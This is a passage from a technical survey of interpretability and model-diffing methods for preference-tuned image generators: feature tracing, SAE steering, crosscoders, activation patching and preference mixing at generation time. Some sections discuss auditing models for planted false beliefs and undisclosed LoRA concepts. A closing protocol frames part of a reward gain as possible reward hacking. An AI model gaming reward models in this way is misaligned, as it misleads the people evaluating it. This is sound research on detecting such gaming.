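Steering shows how a feature changes the picture, but not what made the feature active. DifFRACT, a method by Mazur and colleagues, traces a feature in FLUX.1 Schnell back to earlier features in both the image and the prompt. It replaces the MLPs, the small networks that process each position separately within a layer, with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations at one point.

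For a given prompt and denoising step, DifFRACT fixes the attention weights and some scaling factors at the values they took in that run. What remains is linear in the active features, so the input to a target feature splits into a sum of contributions:

$$A = z\,(g \odot m)^{\top} f .$$

Here $z$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $f$ is its output direction. The generator multiplies that output by the values in $m$, and $g$ measures how the target responds to a small change in the activations. If $z$ is 2 and each unit of $z$ raises the target's input by 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. A negative contribution means the earlier feature suppresses the target.

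In 20 such traces, contributions from the prompt side of the network fell from 90% of the total at the first of four denoising steps to 5% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the prompt features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, but suppressing them in the last two never did.

Looking only at which features respond to a word would miss some of the features found this way. For a baseball bat, the trace included features that respond to words such as "glove" and "batter" but not to "bat". When Mazur and colleagues suppressed these context features, the object kept its shape but lost what made it recognisable in 87.5% of pictures, so that a bat became a plain stick. This happened in 27.1% of pictures when they suppressed the features for the object itself.

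Another trace revealed a feature that is active for "dog" and suppresses cat features. Suppressing the dog features turned the dog into a cat in only one of 36 pictures, and inverting the cat-suppressing feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of pictures. The combined test used different strengths from the separate tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature.

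The most careful comparison concerns objects that usually have a particular colour. FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one, because features linked to "stop sign" outweigh those for "white". Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and compared different methods of choosing those three. An annotator who didn't know which method had been used judged 240 pictures for each.

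| How the companions were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| no companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| most different from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| from the trace | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The trace did better than steering with one feature. For colour, its lead over steering with features that are often active together was not statistically significant, and an ordinary SAE can find such features without tracing. Its main benefit on this model was destroying fewer objects. On FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the trace led by 19 and 24 percentage points for colour, but a vision-language model was the only judge there. All the edits used strong suppression, which could still ruin the picture. With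 "a blue strawberry on a white plate", suppressing the traced features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 attempts, perhaps because colour helps make a strawberry recognisable.

A trace explains one feature, not a whole image, and it is incomplete. For features on the image side, named features accounted for 46% of the contributions and errors for 30%. The method also can't explain why the network attends to one word more than another, because it fixes the attention weights. One trace takes about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, and Mazur and colleagues looked through roughly 2,000 features to find good cases.

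### From a text description to an edit

Someone who wants a red dress in a generated image first has to find the right feature among thousands. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for diffusion transformers without labelling any features. For each feature, it collects the 64 images that activate the feature most and cuts out the patch of each image where the activation is strongest. SigLIP 2, a network that represents images and text in the same space, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. D-Scope then picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for the text "red dress".

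This search can return a feature for dresses instead of one for red, so a contrastive version subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and searches with the difference. The steering formula is like the one used for SDXL Turbo, except that the strength is relative to the typical size of the activations at each step, so a strength of 0.15 always adds a change 15% as large as a typical activation at that step.

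Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which generate in one step, and on SANA, the multi-step model behind SANA-Sprint. The gain is how much SigLIP 2's match between the text and the target region increases. The outside change is a standard measure of how visibly the rest of the picture differs, so lower is better. Both are multiplied by 1,000, and the first two rows average over 15 SAEs.

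| Edit | SANA-Sprint, gain | SANA-Sprint, outside | Nitro, gain | Nitro, outside | SANA, gain | SANA, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one feature, direct search | 21.8 | 161 | 17.9 | 58 | 19.8 | 222 |
| one feature, contrastive search | 30.6 | 160 | 19.9 | 52 | 28.4 | 239 |
| whole activation difference | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |

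The method in the third row uses the difference between the activations for the original and the rewritten prompt, so it requires generating the target picture first. With the best SAEs, steering a single feature achieved 86% of that method's gain on both SANA models and 78% on Nitro. Steering also changed the rest of the picture much less than rewriting the prompt did.

However, finding a more relevant feature did not reliably make the edit more local. The contrastive search increased the gain for all 15 SAEs on all three generators, but it reduced the outside change for only 14 of the 15 on Nitro, eight on SANA-Sprint and none on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the search uses the patches that activate a feature, whereas the effect on the picture depends on what the feature's direction adds to the network. More strength doesn't always help either. For one feature, doubling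 the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change without increasing the gain.

The reported gains probably overstate somewhat what a user could expect, because each edit is reported at the strength that worked best, and SigLIP 2 is used both to choose the feature and to judge the outcome. Using a separate judge and a fixed strength would give a better estimate. The SANA results provide further evidence that features persist through additional training, since the SAEs were trained only on SANA-Sprint.

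Xu and colleagues also found that accurate reconstruction is a poor indicator of how many features an SAE offers for this kind of control. Of the 150 SAEs they trained, one explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. Its unused features resemble the dead features in FLUX.1.

### Reading preference from an untuned network

A generator may also represent whether people are likely to prefer the picture it is making. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*. They froze the generator's weights and added a few trainable vectors, called registers. As the generator processes a noisy latent, the registers collect information from its image and text activations through attention. The registers don't feed back into the generator, so its picture stays the same. A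 small trained network turns the registers into a preference score.

To train the registers, Feng and colleagues add the same noise to two pictures and optimize the score to match an ordinary reward model's ranking of the clean versions. At a noise level of 0.8, where the latent is 80% noise and 20% picture, the registers predicted these rankings better than the other methods tested for scoring noisy latents.

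The score can also guide generation, because its derivative shows how to change the latent to raise it. At each step, Feng and colleagues add a correction to the frozen generator's next latent $\mu$:

$$z_{\text{next}} = \mu + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(\Delta)\,\hat g .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the generator's normal change to the latent, RMS measures its average size, and $\hat g$ is the derivative, rescaled to an average size of one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the correction is a tenth as large as the normal change. The correction raised reward scores without changing any weights. Tuning a generator with the corrected latents as training targets took up to 33 times fewer GPU hours than reinforcement learning.

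A generator's activations contain enough information to predict a reward model's ranking well before the picture is finished. The registers and the network behind them are trained, so they could compute a score from ordinary features such as layout and colour, and the generator may not have a feature for preference. The result also doesn't show that the generator uses this information when it generates an image. The target came from reward models instead of people, so the score may share their bias towards attractive faces.

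### New features or stronger old ones

These results make it plausible that preference tuning mainly strengthens features the base model already has. Generators have features for texture, colour and style, and changing their strength alters the picture without any new weights. Guidance from the registers also raises reward scores in a frozen generator. But this only shows that existing features could be enough. Tuning changes the weights and may still create new features.

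Tuning could also change what activates a feature. In the stop-sign example, the feature for red was the same whether the sign came out red or white, but the balance between its inputs from "stop sign" and "white" differed. Tuning could shift such a balance for many prompts without adding a feature or changing what any feature does to the picture.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to train an SAE on the base model and run it on the tuned model's activations. If only the feature strengths have changed, the SAE should reconstruct these activations about as well as it does the base model's, whereas a new feature would add to the error. However, the SAE already leaves some variance unexplained, so the extra error from a small new feature could easily go unnoticed.

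If a second SAE is trained on the tuned model, a feature that appears only in that SAE may be an accident of training, because ordinary SAEs can learn different features from each random start. Surkov and colleagues cite early results from language models that suggest the features are largely the same across starts. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs only once, so their results can't show whether this holds for image generators. Training two SAEs on the base model from different random starts would show how often features differ by accident.

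## Finding the internal features that tuning changed

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find how they differ. A base model and its tuned version have the same layers, so researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other, copy activations between the two networks, or represent both with one dictionary of features. Subtracting weights takes the least compute but explains the least. Copying activations shows where a change takes effect, and a shared dictionary can help describe the change in words. Most of these methods come from work on language models.

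### Weight differences

Let $\Delta W$ be a tuned weight matrix minus the base matrix $W$. The simplest summary of the change is its relative size, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert / \lVert W \rVert$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing this ratio across layers shows where training changed the weights most, but not what the change does, because a layer may rarely receive the inputs that the change affects.

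A singular value decomposition gives more detail. It splits $\Delta W$ into pairs of directions, each with an input direction $v_j$, an output direction $u_j$ and a strength $\sigma_j$, called the singular value. The matrix measures how much of the input lies along $v_j$, multiplies that by $\sigma_j$, and adds the resulting amount of $u_j$ to the output. The squared size of the response to an input $x$ is therefore

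$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^\top x)^2 .$$

Suppose a LoRA has two directions, with singular values of 3 and 1. An input with a component of 0.8 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second produces a squared response of $9 \times 0.64 + 1 \times 0.01 = 5.77$. If the two components are swapped, the squared response is $9 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.64 = 0.73$, about an eighth as much. An input at right angles to both directions produces a response of zero.

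*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang et al., 2026) used this formula to find out what an unlabelled LoRA had learned to draw. The paper tested the method on LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, each trained on a real or invented person, an anime character or an art style. A program scores each prompt by how well its text vectors align with the two strongest input directions of each matrix. It uses only the matrices in the text encoder and those that compute keys and values in cross-attention. Their inputs depend only on the prompt, so the program can score a prompt without generating a picture. It searches combinations of words for the best-aligned prompts, then generates pictures from them with and without the LoRA. It selects a prompt whose LoRA pictures are consistent and clearly differ from the base model's.

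The table shows how far the resulting Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures were from the LoRA's true subject. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between CLIP representations, so lower is better.

| How the program chose the prompt | Distance from the true subject |
|---|---|
| strongest directions, then picture check | 0.114 |
| strongest directions, no picture check | 0.130 |
| random directions, then picture check | 0.334 |
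| weakest directions, then picture check | 0.398 |
| picture check on unguided prompts | 0.393 |
| VisDiff, from pictures only | 0.383 |

Alignment with the weights accounted for nearly all of the result, and the picture check added little. This is good evidence that the strongest directions lead to prompts that bring out the subject, but weaker evidence that alignment predicts how much any given picture will change.

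Preference tuning would be a harder case. These LoRAs each learned one subject, with a trigger word in every training caption, and the search often pieced that word together, whereas a preference LoRA has no trigger. For a LoRA of the game character Chun-Li, the best prompt contained "chunli". When Qiu and colleagues trained LoRAs of people with meaningless strings as triggers, the average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252. Art styles, which are closer to what preference tuning alters, had distances of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on Stable Diffusion XL.

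Tuning may also spread its effect over many directions, but that seems to be a smaller obstacle. Qiu and colleagues added a training penalty that evened out the update's singular values. By their measure of concentration, the penalty spread the update from the equivalent of about eight equally strong directions to about 77, but the average distance rose only from 0.112 to 0.162.

The more basic problem is that the method ignores layers whose input depends on the image being generated. If tuning makes the lighting warmer through those layers, the search will miss the change. Even a successful search finds only the prompts a LoRA responds to most strongly. The output directions $u_j$ determine what the LoRA does in response, and they have no labels.

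### Copying activations between models

Activation patching copies one layer's activations from the tuned model into the base model, runs the rest of the base network as usual, and measures how the base model's behaviour changes. If it behaves more like the tuned model, the copied activations account for at least part of tuning's effect.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and its instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 prompts, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The quantity of interest is the margin

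$$m = \log p(y^+ \mid c) - \log p(y^- \mid c) .$$

A layer's effect is the change in the base model's margin when that layer's activations are copied into it. If the copy raises the margin from −1 to 0.5, the effect is 1.5. The effect was concentrated in the middle of the network's 16 layers, and a regression that forces weak predictors to zero kept only layer 8. At layer 9, copying only the four strongest components of the activations had about the same effect as copying all of them (161.6 versus 160.3). Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a few directions in the middle layers.

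The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one pair of models, and Chaudhury says the tuned one was produced by supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment isn't a clean test of preference tuning. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so larger activation differences in that layer went with smaller gains. The weak effect of the late layers is also puzzling. If the copy covers every token, copying the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model's own margin, because almost nothing comes after it. A higher peak in the middle layers would then mean that the mixed network has a larger margin for the preferred answers than the tuned model does, so the peak would be a poor guide to which layers produce the tuned model's margin.

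### Sparse updates with local effects

Studies of the weights seem to contradict Chaudhury. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, which the paper defines to include DPO and similar preference methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights did not change. With DPO, 81.4% were unchanged in a model with 8 billion parameters and 95.2% in one with 70 billion. The changed weights were spread about evenly over the layers, and the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank, where rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

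A weight update can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with nonzero values all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.02% nonzero entries, but it acts on all 4,096 input directions.

A weight counted as unchanged may still have received a small update, because these models store each weight with only two or three significant digits. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring storable values are about 0.0001 apart, so a much smaller change can be lost in rounding. Rounding can't fully explain the unchanged weights, though, because supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged under the same test. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training on text similar to what the model already generates. The KL penalty had little effect on the difference.

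Tuning can change every layer and still have an effect concentrated in a few directions at one layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. If tuning makes each of the first eight layers add 0.1 more of some direction, the total after layer 8 has shifted by 0.8. Copying the activations at layer 8 transfers all of that shift, although no single layer changed much. A full-rank change can also be concentrated in a few directions, because rank counts weak and strong directions equally. If one direction has a singular value of 10 and 999 others have 0.1, the rank is 1,000, but the first direction accounts for 91% of the sum of squares.

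The pattern of weight changes also depends on the training method. A LoRA update is low-rank by design and usually changes nearly every entry of the weight matrix, the reverse of what Mukherjee and colleagues found. We would therefore learn nothing about human preference from finding a low-rank update in an image generator tuned with LoRA.

Models can also behave similarly without having similar weight changes. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that different developers had trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Within each layer, the updates of two such models were almost at right angles. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60% against 37% expected by chance. These findings are compatible because updates can change the same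 weights in different directions. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) affect the same two weights and are at right angles. Two image generators could likewise learn the same preferences through very different updates, so comparing their weights might reveal nothing in common.

### One dictionary for both models

Features can describe what the activations contain. The simplest approach is to run the base model's SAE on both the base and tuned models and compare how strongly each feature responds. Surkov and colleagues transferred features from SDXL Turbo to SDXL, which suggests that this could work for closely related image generators. However, the base model's SAE has no feature for anything that tuning introduced.

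A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models. In the form that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe, it takes the activations of both models for the same input, averages their encoded values and keeps the strongest features:

$$h = S\!\left(\tfrac12\bigl(E_{\text{base}}\,x_{\text{base}} + E_{\text{tuned}}\,x_{\text{tuned}}\bigr)\right), \qquad \hat x_{\text{base}} = D_{\text{base}}\,h, \qquad \hat x_{\text{tuned}} = D_{\text{tuned}}\,h .$$

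The two models share the feature strengths $h$, but each has its own decoder $D$. Feature $j$ therefore has two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$, and their lengths show how much each model uses it. The relative decoder norm puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert} .$$

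The value is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and 0.9 when the length is 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned model. If tuning only doubles a feature's strength wherever it occurs, the value is 0.67. A value near 1 suggests a new feature.

A crosscoder can also wrongly identify a feature as new to the tuned model. The sparsity penalty used in training can shrink the feature's direction to zero in the base model even though the base model uses the feature. The crosscoder may instead learn two separate features for the same concept, one for each model. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, instead of penalising their strength, reduces both errors.

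Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the training loss more than a feature that helps with only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's directions at zero. On artificial data where the correct features were known, this variant found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives. They accept this for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily. Someone who wants to name the main effects of preference tuning may prefer fewer false positives, even if some features are missed.

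Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address small changes. Suppose the part of the activations that two models share has a squared size of 100, and tuning adds a change of squared size 1 to one input in a hundred. The change then makes up about one ten-thousandth of what the crosscoder has to reconstruct, and training will mostly ignore it. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss on the difference between the two activations, where the shared part cancels:

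$$L_\Delta = \bigl\lVert (x_{\text{tuned}} - x_{\text{base}}) - (D_{\text{tuned}} - D_{\text{base}})\,h_\Delta \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Only the features in $h_\Delta$, which the method reserves for differences, can reduce this loss. Part of the training text consists of answers that one of the two models generated, and both networks process the same answers, so the data include situations where the models are likely to differ.

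Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten language models with known quirks, such as a false belief that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. They counted a success if steering with at least one of the three highest-ranked features changed the relevant behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. When they compared a model with an identical copy, the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference.

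They also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they define this to mean only that the method found a working feature for every model. In most cases just one of the top three features affected the behaviour, so the others were false positives in the usual sense. A high relative norm also doesn't prove that a feature is new. Steering the base model with the baking feature made it endorse the false claim, so the base model could already respond to that direction.

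Transcoder adapters, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, introduced, look for changes in what the network computes. They keep each MLP of the base model and train a sparse network $T$ to supply what is missing:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) .$$

Every feature in $T$ then describes part of the difference, and this takes few features. In the main example, an average of 1.4 were active per token, whereas describing a full computation with a transcoder typically takes 20 to 200.

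The example compared a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. Only about 9% of the features related to reasoning itself, while 37% responded to technical content and 48% to ordinary language. Fine-tuning had therefore changed much more than its apparent purpose required. Hu and colleagues traced the model's use of words such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the features. Removing those features from the adapter shortened answers by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks.

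The adapters use the tuned model's attention directly, so they don't capture how tuning changed it. That would be a serious gap in image generators, where the prompt influences the image through attention. If a LoRA changes only the attention matrices, the base and tuned models have identical MLPs and the adapter has nothing to learn.

### Does preference tuning lean on style?

Two studies of language models used features to examine preference tuning itself. Both concern SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

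*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model, with a version further tuned with SimPO. A crosscoder trained on this pair found no features unique to either model. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO mostly adjusts what an instruction-tuned model already has. But their crosscoder may have missed small changes, a weakness that Delta-Crosscoder addresses.

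Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model separately with the original pretrained model. They found 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these features into classes. The researchers report how each class's share of the features changed, and the counts in the table are calculated from those shares.

| Class of feature | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Reported change in share |
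|---|---|---|---|
| languages and grammar | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| safety and moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| code, education and other special skills | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| error handling | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The large percentages are based on very few features. Safety gained one feature, and its share rose mainly because the total was smaller. The 151.7% increase in instruction-following reflects a change from two features to four. Because the two sets come from separately trained crosscoders, differences this small could easily result from chance variation in training.

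The study only weakly supports the idea that SimPO works through style. The share of format features hardly changed. On LMArena's text leaderboard, SimPO raised the model's score by 20 Elo points, or 15 after a statistical correction for style, so style accounts for about a quarter of the gain. In mathematics, however, the correction turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 12.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma models and let preference training change only the strengths of existing SAE features at one layer. For each token, a small adapter computes an adjustment for every feature, then shrinks it toward zero by a fixed threshold, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 0.3, an adjustment of 0.8 becomes 0.5, −0.8 becomes −0.5, and 0.2 becomes 0. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences based on AI ratings.

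A language model then picked out style features, such as those for lists, markup and punctuation, and alignment features, such as those for honesty and safety. Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's adjustments to each group and measured the SimPO loss, which training tries to minimise:

| Adjustments in use | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
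| none (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| all | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| all except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| all except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| all except both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, the adjustments had lowered the loss by 4.41. Switching off the adjustments to style features raised it by 2.54, undoing 58% of the improvement, while switching off the adjustments to alignment features undid 1%. In the larger model, the shares were 21% for style and 6% for alignment. Switching off both groups together undid 45%, more than the sum of the separate effects, so the groups interact. The average effect per feature was about 37 times as large for style as for alignment in the smaller model, and nearly six times as large in the larger one.

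So the SimPO loss can be lowered largely through formatting. Whether ordinary tuning lowers it the same way is less clear, because the adapter ruined the text. The larger model's win rate on a benchmark that compares answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics dropped from 76% to zero. A new adapter without access to style features brought the win rate back up to only 5.6%. The feature labels are also approximate, since their agreement with manual labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Because the dictionary is fixed, the method can't find features that tuning creates.

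The design would suit image generators well. One could freeze a generator, use Diffusion-DPO to adjust only its SAE features, and see whether the tuning relies on features for light, skin texture or fit to the prompt.

### A protocol for an image generator

Qiu and colleagues worked with image generators, but their LoRAs encode people, characters and styles. Surkov and colleagues transferred features between two generators that differ by distillation, not preference tuning. None of the studies in this section applied patching, crosscoders, transcoder adapters or Ferrao and colleagues' FSRL to a preference-tuned image generator. The design below combines their methods in an experiment on Stable Diffusion XL. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

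This method compares two LoRAs of the same shape, trained for the same number of steps. The first is tuned with Diffusion-DPO on preference pairs. The second is a control, trained only on the preferred pictures with the ordinary denoising loss. The control learns whatever the preferred pictures have in common, including properties they share with the rejected ones. A change that appears in the DPO model but not in the control therefore probably depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected pictures. Repeating the DPO run with a new random seed shows which changes occur in only one run, so that they can be set aside.

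To measure the gain, researchers can generate pictures for 1,000 new prompts from all the models, with the same starting noise, guidance scale and number of steps. They can use half of the prompts to look for features and the other half to test them. If the average PickScore is 21.0 for the base model, 21.4 for the control and 22.0 for the tuned model, the gain to explain is the tuned model's 1.0 improvement over the base model.

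To find which blocks carry the gain from tuning, one can copy updates from the tuned network into the base network, one block at a time. At each denoising step of a base-model run, the tuned network receives the same latent, and the chosen block's update from it replaces the one in the base network before the run continues. Classifier-free guidance requires copying separately for the passes with and without the prompt. If copying the updates of block up.0.1 raises the score to 21.5, that block can carry half of the gain. Repeating the test with only the early or only the late steps shows when the block matters.

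The copied update also contains the effects of changes in earlier blocks, so a second test switches on the LoRA in up.0.1 alone. If the score then rises only to 21.1, most of the change begins in earlier blocks and passes through this one.

To rank the features, researchers can train one dictionary on this block's updates from all the models, compare each feature's average strength in the base, control and tuned models, and keep the features that change in both DPO runs. Every network needs to process the same latents, saved from both base and tuned runs. If only the starting noise is matched, the networks receive different latents once the first step differs, and their activations would differ even at layers that tuning left alone.

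**Undo each change.** While the tuned model generates a picture, reset one feature to the strength it would have in the base network for the same latent:

$$u' = u_{\text{tuned}} - \bigl(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\bigr)\, f_j .$$

Here $u_{\text{tuned}}$ is the block's update, $h_j$ the strength of feature $j$ in each network, and $f_j$ the feature's direction. Subtracting only the difference preserves whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The share of the gain that depends on the feature is

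$$\text{share}_j = \frac{r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{undone}}}{r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{base}}} ,$$

where each $r$ is an average score on the test prompts. Illustrative results might look like this:

| Feature | Strength in base | In control | In tuned | Score after undoing | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smooth skin | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 21.70 | 30% |
| warm light | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 21.80 | 20% |
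| blurred background | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 22.00 | 0% |
| all three | | | | 21.40 | 60% |
| three random directions, equal changes | | | | 21.95 | 5% |

In this example, smooth skin contributes most to the gain and hardly changes in the control, so the model learned it from the contrast with the rejected pictures. Warm light increases almost as much in the control, so exposure to the preferred pictures is enough to explain it. The blurred background is a side effect that doesn't raise the reward model's score. Undoing all three features together removes more of the gain than the sum of their separate shares, so they partly substitute for one another. The random directions show how much an untargeted change of the same size lowers the score.

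The remaining 40% could lie in weaker features, in other blocks or in what the dictionary can't reconstruct. Resetting the block's whole update to the base network's value would test the last possibility. If this lowers the score much more than resetting every feature in the dictionary does, the dictionary is missing something important, and a crosscoder with a loss on differences would be the next thing to try.

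Two more tests check whether the label is right. Adding the smooth-skin change to the base model should raise its score, and a separate measurement of skin texture should confirm that the skin in the pictures became smoother. Finally, people should compare the tuned model's pictures with versions in which the change is undone. If undoing smooth skin removes 30% of the gain in PickScore but people like those versions just as much, that part of the gain was reward hacking.

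## Adjusting preferences at generation time

By default, a preference-tuned model runs with its tuning at full strength and with a balance between rewards that the developers chose before training. Users can change the strength and the balance by mixing the weights of several models, mixing their outputs at every denoising step, or using a model that takes the balance as an input. Other controls set a single attribute, such as brightness, and need no preference data. Unlike steering with SAE features, none of these methods requires finding the right feature inside the network first.

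### Averaging the weights of tuned models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tuned one copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies' weights:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i , \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights of the copy tuned on reward $i$, and the user chooses the balance $w$ after training. Two tuning runs are enough for every balance between two rewards, and the averaged network runs as fast as a single model. The final model of the Arena recipe is one example, an equal average of two LoRA updates.

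Averaging the weights of two networks would usually produce a network that works poorly. For example, suppose two networks each have two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming and an outgoing weight, and the network's output is the sum of the two units. In one network, both weights are 2 in the first unit and 0 in the second. In the other, the units are swapped. Both networks multiply their input by 4, but their average has weights of 1 everywhere and multiplies its input by only 2.

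Copies tuned from the same starting network avoid this as long as they stay close to that network. Suppose both copies start as the first network, and tuning raises the incoming weight to 2.1 in one and the outgoing weight to 2.1 in the other. Each copy now multiplies its input by 4.2, and their average multiplies it by $2.05 \times 2.05$, or 4.2025. For small changes, the output depends almost linearly on the weights, so averaging weights has nearly the same effect as averaging outputs. Rame and colleagues prove that averaging is close to optimal for simplified rewards, and otherwise rely on experiments. They note that the method fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

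The image experiment used a private diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic reward models, one trained on a photography dataset and the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. For each reward, the researchers tuned 10% of the model's weights on the better-scoring half of 10,000 generated images. Averaging the weights of the two tuned models gave better trade-offs than training on a combined reward. A mix with 10% or 20% of the manga-influenced model beat the photography model on both scores. The tuning was mild, however, which makes it easier for the two models to stay close together.

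### Mixing outputs at every denoising step

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, mix the models' outputs instead. They start from the ideal tuned model, whose distribution is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the price of the KL penalty. Adding noise to that model's pictures gives

$$p^*_t(z_t) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref},t}(z_t)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\,r(z_0)/\beta} \,\big|\, z_t\bigr] ,$$

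where the average runs over all the pictures $z_0$ that the base model could still make from the noisy latent $z_t$. A noise estimate equals $-\sigma_t$ times the gradient of the log-probability of $z_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Taking logarithms and gradients therefore gives

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{base}} - \sigma_t \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\,r/\beta} \,\big|\, z_t\bigr] \;\approx\; \epsilon_{\text{base}} - \frac{\sigma_t}{\beta}\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[r \,\big|\, z_t\bigr] .$$

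The approximation moves the logarithm inside the average, which makes the correction proportional to the reward. The correction for a weighted sum of rewards is then the weighted sum of the separate corrections, and dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$ multiplies the correction by $\lambda$. This gives a rule for the mix and another for the strength:

$$\epsilon_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i , \qquad \epsilon_\lambda = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}}) .$$

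Suppose one coordinate of the noise estimate is 0.10 in the base model and 0.16 in the tuned model. Applying the tuning at half strength gives $0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.13$, which approximates the effect of doubling the KL penalty, while double strength gives $0.10 + 2 \times 0.06 = 0.22$, which approximates halving it. If a model tuned on another reward gives 0.08, an equal mix of the two tuned models gives 0.12. The strength rule has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with the base model's estimate replacing the estimate made without a prompt. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) applies the same rule to the velocities of flow-matching models.

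A small calculation shows when the approximation fails. Let $q$ be the probability that a noisy latent ends up as a picture scoring 1 rather than 0. The exact correction pushes the latent towards a higher $q$ with a force of

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta} - 1}{1 - q + q\,e^{1/\beta}} .$$

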